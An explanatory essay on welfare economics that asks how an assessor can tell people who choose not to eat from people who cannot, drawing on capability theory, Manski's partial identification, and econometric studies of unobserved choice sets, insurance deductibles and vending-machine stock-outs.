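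The assessor could ask whether the person, on reflection, endorses the motive that keeps her from eating. The religious man does, and many people who recover from anorexia say they did not. But some patients defend their illness while they have it, and people can come to accept a deprivation because they have lived with it for years. Writers on capabilities call this "adaptive preferences".

Robeyns also suggests replacing the yes-or-no answer with a probability, which she calls the robustness of a capability. Someone with a psychiatric condition may have some chance of finding a job, but a more precarious one than she would have without the condition. Similarly, an assessor could estimate how often a woman with anorexia would manage to finish a meal if she tried. Such an estimate is more informative than "could" or "could not", but it leaves out how likely she is to try, which her illness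 also affects.

### When someone else makes the choice

Two parents keep a strict fast for several days and give their four-year-old no food, though the larder is full. A survey that treats the household as one person would record that it had food and declined it. That is true of the parents, but the child can't reach the shelf, and her parents would stop her if she could. She is going hungry because food isn't available to her, so the assessor needs a separate set of options for each person.

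It hardly makes sense to ask what a baby could have chosen. Robeyns argues that we should look at what people achieve, rather than at their options, when they can't choose for themselves, as with infants, people with severe cognitive disabilities and people with advanced dementia. She says that we have a duty to protect their nutrition whether or not they can decide to be well nourished, and that a steward may have to choose on their behalf. An assessor who follows her would count every undernourished infant as deprived, without checking whether the household had food.

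Older children fall between young children and adults. A fourteen-year-old may share her parents' faith and refuse food of her own accord, but whether she could have eaten depends on whether they would have let her. Robeyns asks for "a sufficient level of agency" before we leave people to choose from their capability sets, but she does not specify an age.

### Options that exclude each other

A woman has 10 units of money. Food for the week costs 8 and the medicine she needs costs 7, so she can afford either but not both. She buys the medicine, has 3 units left and goes hungry.

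A woman can afford food or medicine but not both, and she buys the medicine. If a survey asks about each item separately, she truthfully answers that she could have bought food, and the assessor classes her as having declined it. Her neighbour has 15 units of money, buys the same medicine, and fasts with 8 units left. He gives the same answer. The assessor can see the difference only by listing the combinations each could have bought. Leaving aside half portions, the woman could have bought neither item, food alone or medicine alone, while her neighbour could also have bought both.

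Sen's capability set handles this correctly because its members are whole combinations. But many later writers, including Nussbaum, use "capabilities" for the separate things a person can do, and Robeyns says this has become the common usage outside formal economics. This usage is easier to read, but it encourages the mistake of assessing each item separately. A list that gives the woman "the capability to be nourished" and "the capability to be treated" makes her look as well placed as her neighbour. An assessor who cares about both should ask whether any one combination open to the person includes enough of each. None of the woman's combinations does, so she is deprived whether she buys food or treatment.

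### When availability depends on what other people choose

Kaushik Basu's 1987 review of Sen's *Commodities and Capabilities* raised a related problem, that the options open to one person often depend on what others do. Robeyns illustrates it with a teenager whose family can afford higher education for only one child. He can go to university only if none of his older siblings has already gone. Once his sister enrols he can no longer go, although nothing about him has changed. Whether an assessor counts university as available to him therefore depends on the date she chooses.

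Basu and López-Calva show that the problem affects the most familiar set of options in economics, the budget set. Suppose Ann and Ben are the only two traders. Ann starts with ten loaves and Ben with ten jugs of milk, one loaf trades for one jug, and each ends up with five of both. According to the textbook, Ann could have kept eight loaves and bought two jugs. But if Ben sticks to his five loaves, only five remain for her, so she can only choose bundles with no more than five of each. They also point out that we could add many bundles to Ben's set without changing the outcome, as long as he likes each of them less than the one he has, yet he would seem much freer if we judged by the size of his set. Schokkaert notes that the trading problem is less severe with many consumers, because no single person then moves the price, but he thinks Basu's point holds generally.

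G. A. Cohen explored the same kind of dependence in "The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom" (1983). Ten people are in a locked room with one heavy key. Whoever picks it up can open the door and leave, but the door then closes for good on the others, so at least nine people stay locked in whatever happens. Nobody goes for the key. Cohen argued that each of the ten is free to leave, because nobody would stop any one of them who tried, but that each has this freedom only as long as the others don't use theirs.

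Cohen argued that each worker under capitalism is free to leave the working class, because there are more ways out than workers trying to use them. He did not think that this made the workers free as a group. *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?* (Cohen, 1985) defends this argument against the philosopher George Brenkert.

The same structure can make a count of starving people very unstable. Suppose a relief kitchen has ten meals for a hundred villagers, and nine of them eat. Given what the others did, each of the remaining ninety-one could have had the last meal, so an assessor who considers them one at a time counts nobody as starving. If a tenth person eats, none of the remaining ninety could have had a meal, and the count rises from zero to ninety. In both cases the kitchen could feed at most ten people, so at least ninety had to go hungry. The assessor should report that number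 too, because it doesn't depend on how many people ate.

Why a meal is left over may also matter. Basu and López-Calva describe a party with a hundred guests and ten chairs, where one chair stays empty because most people prefer to stand. Every guest seems free to sit. They compare this with a train compartment with ten seats and a hundred ticket holders, where one seat stays empty because nobody wants to seem rude by grabbing it. They think it would be wrong to say that everyone on the train is free to sit, even though people behave the same way in both cases. They conclude that one person's freedom can depend on another person's preferences. It may be simpler to say that the other passengers' wishes make it embarrassing to sit down. Either way, an observer who only counts empty seats, or leftover meals, will treat the two cases alike.

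Other people can also remove an option without knowing it. Basu and López-Calva present a model by the economist Anthony Atkinson in which a bicycle lets each worker earn more by riding to the next village. Suppose that it raises everyone's earnings by half, that a bicycle costs 1 unit to make, and that earnings are spread evenly between 4 and 10. A single seller makes the most profit by charging 3, so a bicycle pays for itself only for those who earn at least 6. If the top earners get richer and the range stretches to 14, the seller raises the price to 4, and a worker who earns 7 is now priced out. His legs, his wages and the village's ability to make bicycles are all as before. (He could still find 4 units if he had to, so even here the assessor needs a view on cost.)

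One proposed solution is to describe options as actions instead of results. Basu and López-Calva note that the moves open to a player in a game don't depend on the moves others make. All hundred villagers can join the queue at the kitchen, but to judge whether they could have eaten, the assessor has to assume something about who else would have queued. Schokkaert asks how to compare a person's capabilities in two games where her own moves are the same but the other players' moves differ. Robeyns agrees with Basu that what matters is whether an option is truly open given other people's choices, and says that writers on capabilities have done relatively little work on what conditions a capability set should meet.

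### Options that last only while someone permits them

A woman has no money, but her landlord sends her dinner every evening, out of kindness and without conditions. He could stop whenever he liked. On a fast day she sends the dinner back. She is fasting by every test so far, since the meal was there, she knew about it and it was free.

Pettit's 2003 paper, as Robeyns summarises it, distinguishes the freedom of having options from what he calls agency-freedom, which concerns a person's standing among other people. The standard example of someone without agency-freedom is a slave, who is subject to another person's will even if a generous master allows many options. The woman with the landlord is not a slave, but her dinner depends on his will in a similar way. Robeyns treats capabilities as a matter of having options, so on her account the woman has the capability to eat.

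Sen took a similar view in *The Idea of Justice*. He compared three cases of a disabled person who needs help to leave her house. In the first, nobody helps her. In the second, volunteers or a public service always help her, and in the third, she has paid helpers who must do as she says. Sen thought the capability approach rightly marks the large difference between having no help and having it, even if the helpers act from goodwill. He accepted that the difference between goodwill and a right to help is also important, but he wanted a separate idea of freedom, alongside capability, to capture it.

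Pettit's concern is different from a concern about risk. The philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner De-Shalit argue that we should consider how secure a person's achievements are, and count her vulnerability even if the loss never comes. That would cover a landlord who is likely to change his mind but not one who never will, and Pettit's point applies to both. It would also treat the woman like a farmer whose crop is equally likely to fail, even though she, unlike the farmer, has to stay on good terms with someone in order to eat. An assessor interested only in whether she eats tonight can ignore both concerns, but one deciding who needs a legal entitlement to food cannot.

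### Questions to answer before collecting data

An assessor who chooses her test of "could" after seeing the results can often control how many people she counts as starving. She should answer these questions in writing before she sees the results.

1. On what date, or over what period, must the option have been open?
2. Which costs can remove an option, how heavy must they be, and who judges that?
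3. Must the person have known about the option, or been able to find out about it?
4. Which inner obstacles count, and how will we tell them from convictions that the person stands by?
5. Who makes the choice for each person in the household, and for whom will we record only the achievement?
6. Which things must be possible together, and not just one at a time?
7. Are we holding other people's choices fixed, or asking how many people could have taken the option at once?
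8. Does an option count if someone else can withdraw it at will?

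## What outcomes alone can and cannot show

Suppose an assessor has settled what counts as an available option and has a perfect record of who ate and who didn't, but no other information. She still can't tell who fasted and who starved. The proof is short and applies to any functioning, not only eating.

### What one observation rules out

Suppose that k bundles of functionings in all might have been open to a person, and an assessor sees her end up with one of them, x. A choice set always contains the bundle the person took, so x is in hers. Each of the other k − 1 bundles may or may not be in it, so 2^(k−1) possible choice sets fit what the assessor saw. That is 16 sets if k is five and 512 if k is ten.

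Any set that contains x could have led the person to x, because someone who likes x better than everything else on the list would choose it from that set. So observing x rules out none of these sets, from the one that contains only x to the one that contains the whole list. In Sen's example k is 2, and the two sets are {u}, which is the woman's, and {u, w}, which is the man's.

The argument is lopsided. If a person eats, she had food. If she doesn't eat, we learn nothing about whether she had any.

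Knowing her tastes would help a little. Suppose she always takes the available bundle she likes best, and x is third in her ranking of the five. The two she prefers to x must have been unavailable, or she would have taken one of them. The two she likes less may or may not have been available, so 4 of the 16 possible sets remain. But if x is her favourite, as going without food may be for a devout person on a fast day, her ranking rules out none of the 16.

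Economists who study purchases often face the same problem. In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019) give the example of a researcher who knows where a student enrolled but not which colleges admitted her. They write that researchers most commonly assume, often implicitly, that everyone could choose from the full list or from a known part of it. The paper assumes only that each person had some minimum number of options, which must be at least two. With two options, a person who takes the best one open to her can't end up with the worst thing on the list, because her other option would have been better. If people may have had only one option, the researcher can learn nothing about preferences from the model. A hunger surveyor can't assume that everyone had at least two options, because if the only options are eating and not eating, that would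 mean everyone had food.

Barseghyan and colleagues applied their method to car insurance, where households choose a deductible, the part of a claim they pay themselves. They found that more than three in four households must have chosen from less than the full menu. This finding depends on a theory of how households weigh risks, as well as on the choices themselves. The recorded choice would be the same for a household that considered the whole menu and chose badly as for one that never saw part of it. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of this field, uses one term for both options a person didn't have and options she didn't think about, neither of which can be seen in what she chose.

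### A village where 200 people do not eat

Observing more people does not show whether those who did not eat could have eaten. Suppose a survey finds that 200 of a village's 1,000 people ate nothing that day. The other 800 ate, so they had food. Each of the 200 may or may not have had food, so the number of people who could not eat is anywhere from 0 to 200. It is 0 if the village is prosperous and all 200 were fasting, and 200 if none of them were fasting and their families' crops had failed.

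The economist Charles Manski developed a general method for such cases, called partial identification. Econometricians call a quantity identified if the data and assumptions together fix it uniquely, and they used to treat identification as all or nothing. In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003), Manski points out that data which do not fix a quantity may still confine it to a range. He first works out the range without any assumptions about the people he can't observe, then checks how much each added assumption narrows it.

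To find the range for the share of people with some feature, he gets the lowest possible share by supposing that none of the unobserved people have it, and the highest by supposing that all of them do. In the village, the feature is having no food. The assessor knows that none of the 800 who ate have this feature, so the lowest share is 0 and the highest is 0 + 0.2 = 0.2.

Sampling error is a different problem, and a larger sample reduces it. Suppose the 1,000 people are a random sample from a large province. The share of the province that doesn't eat is then probably within 2.5 percentage points of 20 per cent, and a sample of 100,000 would cut that margin to about a quarter of a point. The assessor would have a more precise upper limit on the share without food, but the lower limit would still be 0, even if she surveyed everyone. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice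 under Uncertainty*, defines an identification problem as one that remains when the number of observations is unlimited.

Errors in the record are a separate problem. Suppose 30 of the 200 ate in secret and told the surveyor that they were fasting. A blood test might expose them, and the number who could not eat would then be between 0 and 170. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, counts measurement errors among identification problems, since a bigger survey with the same faulty questions only repeats them. Better measurement of eating can correct these errors, but even exact measurement cannot show whether someone who didn't eat had food.

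Statisticians often handle missing information by assuming that the people they could not observe resemble the people they could. Here, the assessor would assume that the 200 all had food, as the 800 did, and would report that nobody was starving. Manski notes that the data can't refute an assumption that concerns only the missing information.

### The uptake formula

The assessor lacks one number, the share of people with food who fast. Call it f, so that uptake is 1 − f. Let n be the share of the village that doesn't eat and u the share without food. The people who do not eat are everyone without food, plus a share f of the remaining 1 − u. So

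n = u + (1 − u)f

Multiplying out gives n − f = u(1 − f), and therefore

u = (n − f)/(1 − f)

In the village n is 0.20, and the answer depends on f as follows.

| Share of people with food who fast (f) | People without food | People with food | People fasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 800 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 158 | 842 | 42 |
| 0.10 | 111 | 889 | 89 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 1,000 | 200 |

In every row, 200 people do not eat, so all the rows fit the survey equally well. The share f can't be above 0.20, because more than 200 people would then be fasting.

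The same f makes outcome data a much less accurate guide to starvation where hunger is rare than in a famine. Suppose 1 in 100 people with food fasts. If 500 of the village's 1,000 people don't eat, about 495 have no food, and an assessor who counts all 500 as starving is nearly right. If only 20 don't eat, about 10 have no food, and counting all 20 as starving gives twice the true number.

### Four assumptions that narrow the range

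**Everyone who has the option takes it.** This assumption sets f to 0, so all 200 people have no food. Sen relied on it when he treated life expectancy as a freedom, arguing that the option to live longer is "typically grabbed by each individual". He added in a note that a person can always choose to die sooner but can't always choose to survive an illness. So nearly everyone could choose a short life, and people differ in the longest life they could have. If they all take the longest, how long they live shows how long they could have lived.

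The assumption that people live as long as they can is not exactly true, since some smoke, climb mountains or refuse treatment, but Sen's comparisons do not require it to be. In 1984, life expectancy in South Africa was 16 years lower than in Sri Lanka. If the two peoples had been equally free to live long, South Africans would have had to choose to give up an average of 16 more years of life than Sri Lankans did.

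Another of Sen's comparisons requires an even weaker assumption. In England and Wales, life expectancy rose by between 1 and about 4 years in most decades from 1901 to 1960, but by 6.5 to 7 years in each of the two decades that included a world war. Sen attributes the difference to the wartime public distribution of food and health care. To count this as a gain in freedom, we only have to assume that people's desire to stay alive did not suddenly grow stronger.

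For eating, the assessor can test the assumption if she can find people who certainly have food. If any of them do not eat, f is above 0.

**Fasting is as common among the poor as among the rich.** Suppose 200 of the villagers are rich and all have food, but 20 of them don't eat. Those 20 must be fasting, so at most 180 people have no food. If the poor who have food fast at the same rate, f is 0.10 for them too. Of the 800 poorer villagers, 180 don't eat, so n is 0.225 and the formula gives about 111 people without food.

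The poor may fast at a higher or lower rate than the rich. If they are more devout and 20 per cent of those with food are fasting, only 25 people have none. But they may do heavy work that makes fasting hard, and if only 2 per cent of those with food are fasting, 167 people have none. The survey would contradict the assumption of equal rates only if a smaller share of the poor than of the rich went without eating, because u would then be negative. If the assessor is confident only that f is between 0.05 and 0.15 among the poor, she can conclude that between 71 and 147 people have no food.

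If we assume that a person's options are the same today as yesterday, then a woman who ate on Monday but not on Tuesday could have eaten on Tuesday. But hunger often starts when people's options change. Sen notes that many modern famines happened when food was relatively plentiful, because particular groups, such as landless labourers and fishermen, lost the means to get it. These people had been eating before, so an assessor who assumed their options had not changed would class them as fasting just when they began to starve.

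When options are stable, repeated observations can reveal more. Suppose that on each day everyone with food decides afresh whether to fast, with the same probability f, and that 800 people eat on Monday. All 800 have food, so the share who eat again on Tuesday should be 1 − f. If 720 eat again, f is 0.10 and 111 people in the village have no food. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) contains a much more general result for purchases. Three or more choices from the same hidden choice set are enough to work out how choice sets and choices are distributed in a population.

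The two-day calculation depends on people varying what they do. If the same 200 people are keeping a week-long fast, everyone who eats on Monday eats again on Tuesday. The calculation then gives an f of 0, and the assessor reports that 200 people have no food when everyone has some. She can't detect an option that someone has but never takes, however long she watches.

Suppose an assessor assumes that richer people have every option that poorer people have. If a poor woman eats, then everyone richer could have eaten, and those who didn't were fasting. The count then depends heavily on a few cases. If the poorest man in the village gets a meal from a temple, the assessor has to conclude that all 200 people who didn't eat were fasting. But the temple may feed only the destitute, so someone slightly better off couldn't have eaten there. The assumption also overlooks Sen's reasons for looking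 beyond income. A richer person may be disabled, or her family may control what she eats.

Assuming that options last from day to day, or that they grow with wealth, can only show that somebody had food. Either assumption can bring the upper limit on the number of people starving below 200, but neither can raise the lower limit above 0, because whatever the survey records, everyone who didn't eat may have had food and declined it. To conclude that anyone is starving, the assessor needs either an assumption about whether people eat the food available to them or another kind of evidence, such as what people do when prices or options change, or what they say when asked.

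### Reporting a range

Manski's Law of Decreasing Credibility describes the assessor's dilemma. The more a researcher assumes, the less credible her conclusions are. An assessor who reports that between 0 and 200 people have no food is certainly right, but a relief office may find that range useless.

Many researchers therefore prefer to give a single figure. Manski thinks they are responding to rewards from other scientists and the public, and calls the temptation "the lure of incredible certitude". He also considers a more principled defence, Occam's razor, the principle that scientists should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, but he knows of no serious reason to believe that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Occam's razor would not settle the village case anyway, because "nobody is fasting" and "everybody has food" are about equally simple and fit the survey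 equally well, yet the first implies that 200 people are starving and the second that none are.

A range can also be enough to act on. Manski recommends choosing the decision whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse a decision turns out than the best one would have. Suppose the cook at a relief kitchen has to decide how many meals to make before he knows how many people will need one, and that leaving a hungry person without a meal is nine times as bad as wasting a meal. If he makes 180, the worst that can happen is that nobody needs them, which wastes 180 meals, or that 200 people do, so that 20 go without, which is equally bad. Every other number has a worse worst case. If he makes 111 because he trusts the estimate that f is 0.10, and nobody is fasting, 89 people go without, which is as bad as wasting 801 meals.

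The cook's answer depends on the figure of nine, which is a value judgement. But someone who plans on 111 meals also judges how bad each mistake would be, without saying so.

### When achievements are a good enough proxy

Most researchers who apply the capability approach use achievements anyway. Fleurbaey (2008), in *Individual well-being and social welfare*, says the empirical literature deals almost exclusively with functionings (what people achieve) because they are observable. Basu and López-Calva think evaluators may have no alternative to using achievements for now, since one person's options depend on what others choose. Researchers who use achievements could accept the proof and reply that achievements usually follow options closely enough.

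That is right for some functionings. Nearly everyone who can stay alive, avoid serious disease or get enough to eat does, so u is close to n. Achievements are the right measure for infants in any case, as Robeyns argued.

Fleurbaey adds that some functionings, such as health and income, directly determine what people are able to do. A healthy woman can travel and take a job, so her health is evidence of the options she will have next. Health is much weaker evidence of the options people had before, because a woman's illness doesn't show whether she could have avoided it. Similarly, a man's low income doesn't show that he could not have earned more, because he may have turned down longer hours.

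The reply fails when many people decline an option, especially if the share who decline differs from group to group. For example, suppose 30 per cent of adults in each of two towns have no job. In the first town, 25 per cent of the people who could get a job don't want one, compared with 5 per cent in the second. By the uptake formula, about 7 per cent of adults in the first town can't get a job, and about 26 per cent in the second.

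The Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes to compare countries, measures what people achieve. The late-1990s version that Basu and López-Calva describe combines life expectancy, income per head (adjusted so that extra income counts for less above a certain level) and an education score, which is two-thirds adult literacy and one-third school enrolment. We can treat a country's score as a measure of its people's freedom only if we assume that they take nearly every chance of a longer life, more schooling and a higher income.

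A weaker assumption is enough to rank countries on any one of these achievements, namely that f, the share of people with the option who don't take it, is the same everywhere. The country where a larger share of people go without then also has a larger share who lack the option. But if f differs, the ranking can be wrong. If 20 per cent of people in one country go without something and f is 0.10, about 11 per cent lack the option. If 15 per cent go without it in another country and f is 0.01, about 14 per cent lack the option.

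It is easier to believe that people with the same options would use them equally when the outcome is survival than when it is schooling. In the figures that Basu and López-Calva reproduce, Kuwait ranks 47 places lower on the index than on income per head, mainly because of low educational achievement. The low rank reflects a lack of freedom if Kuwaitis without schooling had no school to go to, but part of it reflects uptake if schools had places and people declined them. Even then, a girl whose father kept her at home did not have the option, although her family did. Adult literacy also reflects past options, since whether a woman of sixty can read depends largely on the schools that were open to her fifty years ago.

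Researchers who measure poverty by counting what households lack have to make an assumption, for each item, about whether people would have it if they could. Basu and López-Calva discuss the Swedish Level of Living Surveys as an early example of measuring several dimensions of life at once. The surveys cover nine areas, including health, housing, and recreation and culture. Someone in poor health probably had no way of being well, but someone who never goes to a concert may dislike music.

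An index can reduce the risk of mistaking choice for poverty by counting a household as poor only if it lacks several things at once. If 5 per cent of households decline each of three things they could have, and each decision is independent, only 1 in 8,000 will decline all three. But people often decline several things for the same reason. An Amish family may do without mains electricity, a car and secondary schooling because of its religion. An index that counted these as three deprivations would be wrong about the parents, though perhaps not about the children, who did not choose when to leave school.

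## Inferring options from how choices change

One day's record of who ate in the village of 1,000 shows only that between 0 and 200 people had no food available. Suppose a charity then opens a kitchen in the square with a free hot meal for everyone, and 140 of the 200 people who had not eaten come. Their tastes presumably have not changed since the day before, but the food they can get has, so their response is evidence about what they could get before.

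The 140 were willing to eat, so most of them had probably been unable to get food. But someone who could have bought dinner and skipped it to save money would come too. If s of the 140 were saving money, then the other 140 − s could not get food. The 60 who stayed away may or may not have been able to. An assessor who is confident that s is at most 20 can conclude that between 120 and 200 people could not get food. Without her assumption about savers, the lower limit would still be 0.

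She can test that assumption the next day by giving each of the 140 people enough cash for a meal. Those who were already keeping their dinner money will probably keep this money too, while those who had none will probably buy food. The test isn't perfect, since someone with no money may spend the cash on medicine.

Some of the 140 may also have been fasting until that day and would have eaten anyway. The assessor could check by inviting only half of the 200, picked at random. If 70 of the 100 people she invites eat that day, and 10 of the 100 she doesn't invite also eat, then about 60 in every 100 eat because of the kitchen. She should also watch the 800 who ate the day before. If many of them join the queue, free meals attract people who have food at home, so joining the queue is poor evidence that someone has none.

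### Overlooking an option and lacking it

The 60 who stayed away are harder to interpret. A devout person would refuse the free meal whether or not they had food at home, so a refusal doesn't show that they had food the day before. Others may have wanted to eat but not heard about the kitchen, or been too ill to walk to it.

Economists use the term "consideration set" for the options a person weighs when she chooses. It excludes meals she hasn't heard of and meals she knows she can't reach. She stays at home in both cases, but a poster would help her if she hadn't heard of the meal, and a delivery would help if she couldn't reach it.

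Bhattacharya and Martin (2026), in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, prove that for any population in which people overlook some options and choose the best of the rest, one can describe a second population in which everyone considers every option but the choices are the same at every price and income. In the second population, each person has the same ranking of the options she considered in the first, and values the ones she overlooked so little that no price cut would make her want them. The proof requires only that each person in the first population keeps overlooking the same things as prices change. So even complete data on how purchases respond to prices can't distinguish a woman who doesn't know about the kitchen from a man who would refuse its food on any terms.

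We can tell people who choose not to eat from people who lack the option if everyone would agree to eat for some sum of money. Suppose the kitchen starts paying people to eat and keeps raising the payment. Any of the 60 who still don't come for an enormous sum must then be unaware of the kitchen or unable to reach it. If 45 eventually come, the other 15 never had the option in any useful sense. Bhattacharya and Martin's exact condition is that, for almost everyone, a large enough subsidy must make the option better than all its competitors.

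A sincere faster may not meet that condition. A man who would not break his fast for any money is among the 15, and the assessor counts him as unaware. The method can also fail because news of large payments spreads. If people hear about the kitchen only when it offers a month's wages, their arrival doesn't show that they knew about the free meal. An assessor could check for this by offering only the free meal again. If some of the 45 now come without payment, they probably hadn't known about the kitchen before.

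Some questions can be answered without separating the two. Bhattacharya and Martin's main result is that the whole distribution of the sums people would need to make up for a price change can be worked out from how demand responds to prices and income. This requires no information about which options people considered, as long as their consideration sets stay the same. The result no longer holds if a price rise makes some people stop considering an option. In one of their examples, a small group takes a product when it is free but stops considering it as soon as it costs anything. Their purchases would be the same however much they missed it, so the sum needed to compensate them could be arbitrarily large.

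### Price changes that make people look again

Researchers who assume more about preferences can infer more about people's options. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, use an implication of standard models of choice. Suppose people choose between a default insurance plan, which they keep if they do nothing, and a rival plan. If everyone compares the two, then whichever plan's price rises by a dollar, the same number of people switch to the other plan. Only people who are close to indifferent between the plans switch, and they are the same people in both cases.

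Now suppose some people are "asleep", meaning they keep the default without looking at the rival. A rise in the default's price pushes some of those who are awake to switch and also wakes some sleepers, but a rise in the rival's price wakes nobody. The difference between the two responses therefore measures how many people woke up.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 people have the rival plan. Raising the default's price by a dollar brings the rival 5 more customers, while raising the rival's price by a dollar moves only 2 people to the default. The 3 extra customers must be people who woke up. Dividing 3 by the rival's 100 customers gives the proportional rise in the number awake, which is 3 per cent. For example, if 500 people were awake to begin with, a fifth of them had chosen the rival. For a fifth of the newly awake to make 3 customers, 15 people must have woken, which is 3 per cent of 500.

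This gives the growth in the number awake but not the number itself. To find the number, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume that everyone wakes up if the default becomes expensive enough. They then add up the proportional increases from today's price to that price. If the number awake doubles between the two, half the people are awake today. They also analyse a model in which each product has its own probability of being noticed, which may depend on its price.

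The researchers tested the second model on 149 Yale students. Each student had $25 to spend and made 50 choices among items from the university bookstore. Each screen showed a random selection from a set of ten items at random prices, and more expensive items appeared more often. The researchers then set aside the record of what each screen had shown and tried to recover it from the 7,450 choices.

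A conventional model, which assumes that all ten items were always available, underestimated how much a higher price reduced the students' liking for an item. It gave −0.054, while the figure estimated from the true selections was −0.173. It wrongly attributed frequent purchases of expensive items to students caring little about price, and it undervalued items that had rarely appeared. The two versions of Abaluck and Adams-Prassl's own model gave −0.196 and −0.157. They also estimated the effect of an item's price on its chance of being on the screen at 0.137 and 0.133. The researchers had set this effect at 0.15. Estimates for the rarer items were imprecise.

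The screens never displayed the missing items, so the students had not overlooked them. The model is about attention, but it recovered availability just as well, because unavailable items affect choices in the same way as unnoticed ones. Someone who applied it to the village could estimate how often a meal was among the things people chose from, but not whether the other people had no meal available or hadn't heard of one.

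Abaluck and Adams-Prassl also applied their method to Medicare Part D, the American public prescription drug insurance programme, where more than 90 per cent of members stay in the same plan from year to year. If members stay because changing plans is troublesome, moving them automatically to cheaper plans would only make them opt out. The researchers instead found a high degree of inattention. They estimated that moving everyone would bring negligible benefits on average, but moving only those who would save at least $300 would bring large ones.

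The method's assumptions can be tested because it makes more predictions than it needs. With ten products there are 45 pairs, and each pair gives one difference between responses. A model that combines the two kinds of inattention has to explain all 45 differences with only 10 unknown rates of change. If no set of 10 rates can do so, some assumption is wrong. In the bookstore experiment, the researchers could not reject their model, but they did reject one in which students saw everything and responded differently to the price of each item.

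The method can also fail without anyone noticing. Bhattacharya and Martin construct an example in which everyone considers every option, but the responses to the two prices are unequal because an extra dollar matters more to people who have chosen one product than to people who have chosen another. Equal responses don't show that everyone considers every option either, because people may overlook the same things at every price. Differences in what an extra dollar is worth matter more for food than for drug plans. Food takes up a large part of a poor family's budget, so it is hard to believe that an extra coin is worth the same to them whether or not they have bought dinner.

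### Choices that a full menu cannot explain

Barseghyan and colleagues avoid most of these assumptions because their bounds require only a minimum number of options. Their data, from a large American insurer, cover 111,890 households that first bought collision insurance between 1998 and 2007. Each chose a deductible of $100, $200, $250, $500 or $1,000, at prices that varied between households.

The $200 deductible is the most informative. For every household, moving from $100 to $200 cut the premium by the same amount as moving from $200 to $250. Suppose each move saves $20 a year. A household that accepts an extra $100 of risk to save $20 should also accept an extra $50 to save another $20. So $200 is never the best choice for a household that cares only about average cost, and the researchers found that reasonable caution about risk almost never makes it the best choice either. Yet 15.2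 per cent of households chose it, more than chose $100 (1.1 per cent) and $250 (13.7 per cent) combined.

A household that could not choose $250, or didn't think of it, might sensibly settle for $200. The researchers also found that some groups with higher prices and fewer accidents chose high deductibles less often than other groups, when they should have chosen them more often. From these patterns, they concluded that more than three in four households chose from less than the full menu. At least 11 per cent chose from only three deductibles.

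They don't claim to know why. A sales agent may have quoted only some of the deductibles, or a household may have ruled out the high ones because it could not pay $1,000 after a crash.

Mistakes about people's options also lead to mistakes about their tastes. An earlier study of Israeli drivers, which assumed everyone had the full menu, estimated that the average person would pay $267 above the expected loss to avoid a 10 per cent chance of losing $1,000. When Barseghyan and colleagues allowed for smaller menus, a figure as low as $62 fitted their data. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* shows a similar gap in a study of brands. For one market, the researchers predicted the share one brand would have if everyone considered every brand. The prediction was 17 per cent when they treated the choice sets as known and 50 per cent when they inferred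 them from purchases.

The method would yield no bounds on deductibles if no combination of tastes and menus could produce the observed choices. This didn't happen, although the researchers had to drop 121 households whose choices their model could not explain. They ruled out one simple account, in which every menu of a given size is equally likely. But if households pick $200 because it sounds like a moderate number, the method will wrongly imply that some options were missing from their menus.

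### Snacks that sell out

Price changes alter what an option costs, while a stock-out removes it. In *Demand Estimation under Incomplete Product Availability*, Conlon and Mortimer (2013) studied vending machines that wirelessly reported their stock every four hours. Their earlier working paper describes 54 machines followed over a year.

Suppose 100 people visit a vending machine in an afternoon. Half want crisps, 30 want chocolate and 20 only look. The crisps run out halfway through. Of the 25 people who arrive too late for crisps, 10 buy chocolate and 15 buy nothing. The machine has sold 25 packets of crisps and 40 bars of chocolate, so someone who saw only the totals would think chocolate was more popular. They would underestimate demand for crisps, because the totals omit people who wanted crisps and found none, and overestimate demand for chocolate, because the totals include people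 who bought it as a substitute.

An analyst who knows when the crisps ran out can correct both mistakes, and also learns that 40 per cent of crisp buyers will accept chocolate. Conlon and Mortimer usually knew only that a product had run out sometime within a four-hour period. They started with a guess about people's tastes, estimated how many of the sales came before the product ran out, used those estimates to improve the guess, and repeated the process. In the working paper, the corrected model's estimate of the profits lost through stock-outs was 8 to 12 per cent higher than the estimate from a model that ignored stock-outs.

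The argument assumes that people who arrive after the crisps have gone are like those who arrived before. Conlon and Mortimer defend this by arguing that, although the operator chooses how much to stock, the order in which customers happen to arrive decides who finds the shelf empty. The defence would fail if a school party that especially liked crisps emptied the machine and then stayed in the building. The analyst could look for this by comparing days when crisps ran out with days when the operator had not stocked them. If chocolate sales rise by different amounts in the two cases, different people were probably at the machine.

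*Consider or Choose?* (2023) presents a model in which people differ only in which products they consider. Under this model, a researcher who sees how sales are divided under every menu can work out the whole distribution of consideration sets. The model can be tested because it implies that introducing chocolate takes as many customers from crisps as introducing crisps takes from chocolate. If these numbers differ greatly, people's tastes must matter too, and the estimated consideration sets are wrong.

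Stock-outs mostly provide information about people who wanted what ran out. If a shop runs out of muesli and a woman keeps buying porridge, this doesn't show whether she had noticed the muesli. But if she switches from porridge to something else when the muesli runs out, she must have noticed it. The economists Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay developed this idea in *Revealed Attention* (2012), assuming that removing an option someone hasn't noticed doesn't change which other options she notices.

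If the fasting man starts drinking gruel after a thief takes his dinner, he must have known about the dinner and been refusing it. The starving woman has no dinner, so a theft of dinner cannot change what she does. The man's switch to gruel may be the clearest evidence of fasting that behaviour can provide, but it can happen only if gruel is available and he minds hunger enough to drink it.

### Paying to keep an option

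Letting a man choose between sets of options is a kinder way to find out whether he is fasting than taking away his food. Suppose he is looking for lodgings, and two rooms are identical except that one has a kitchen and costs 5 more a week. If he takes the room with the kitchen and then fasts, the kitchen was worth at least 5 a week to him even though he didn't use it. His choice also shows that he knew about the kitchen, which his not eating alone would not have shown.

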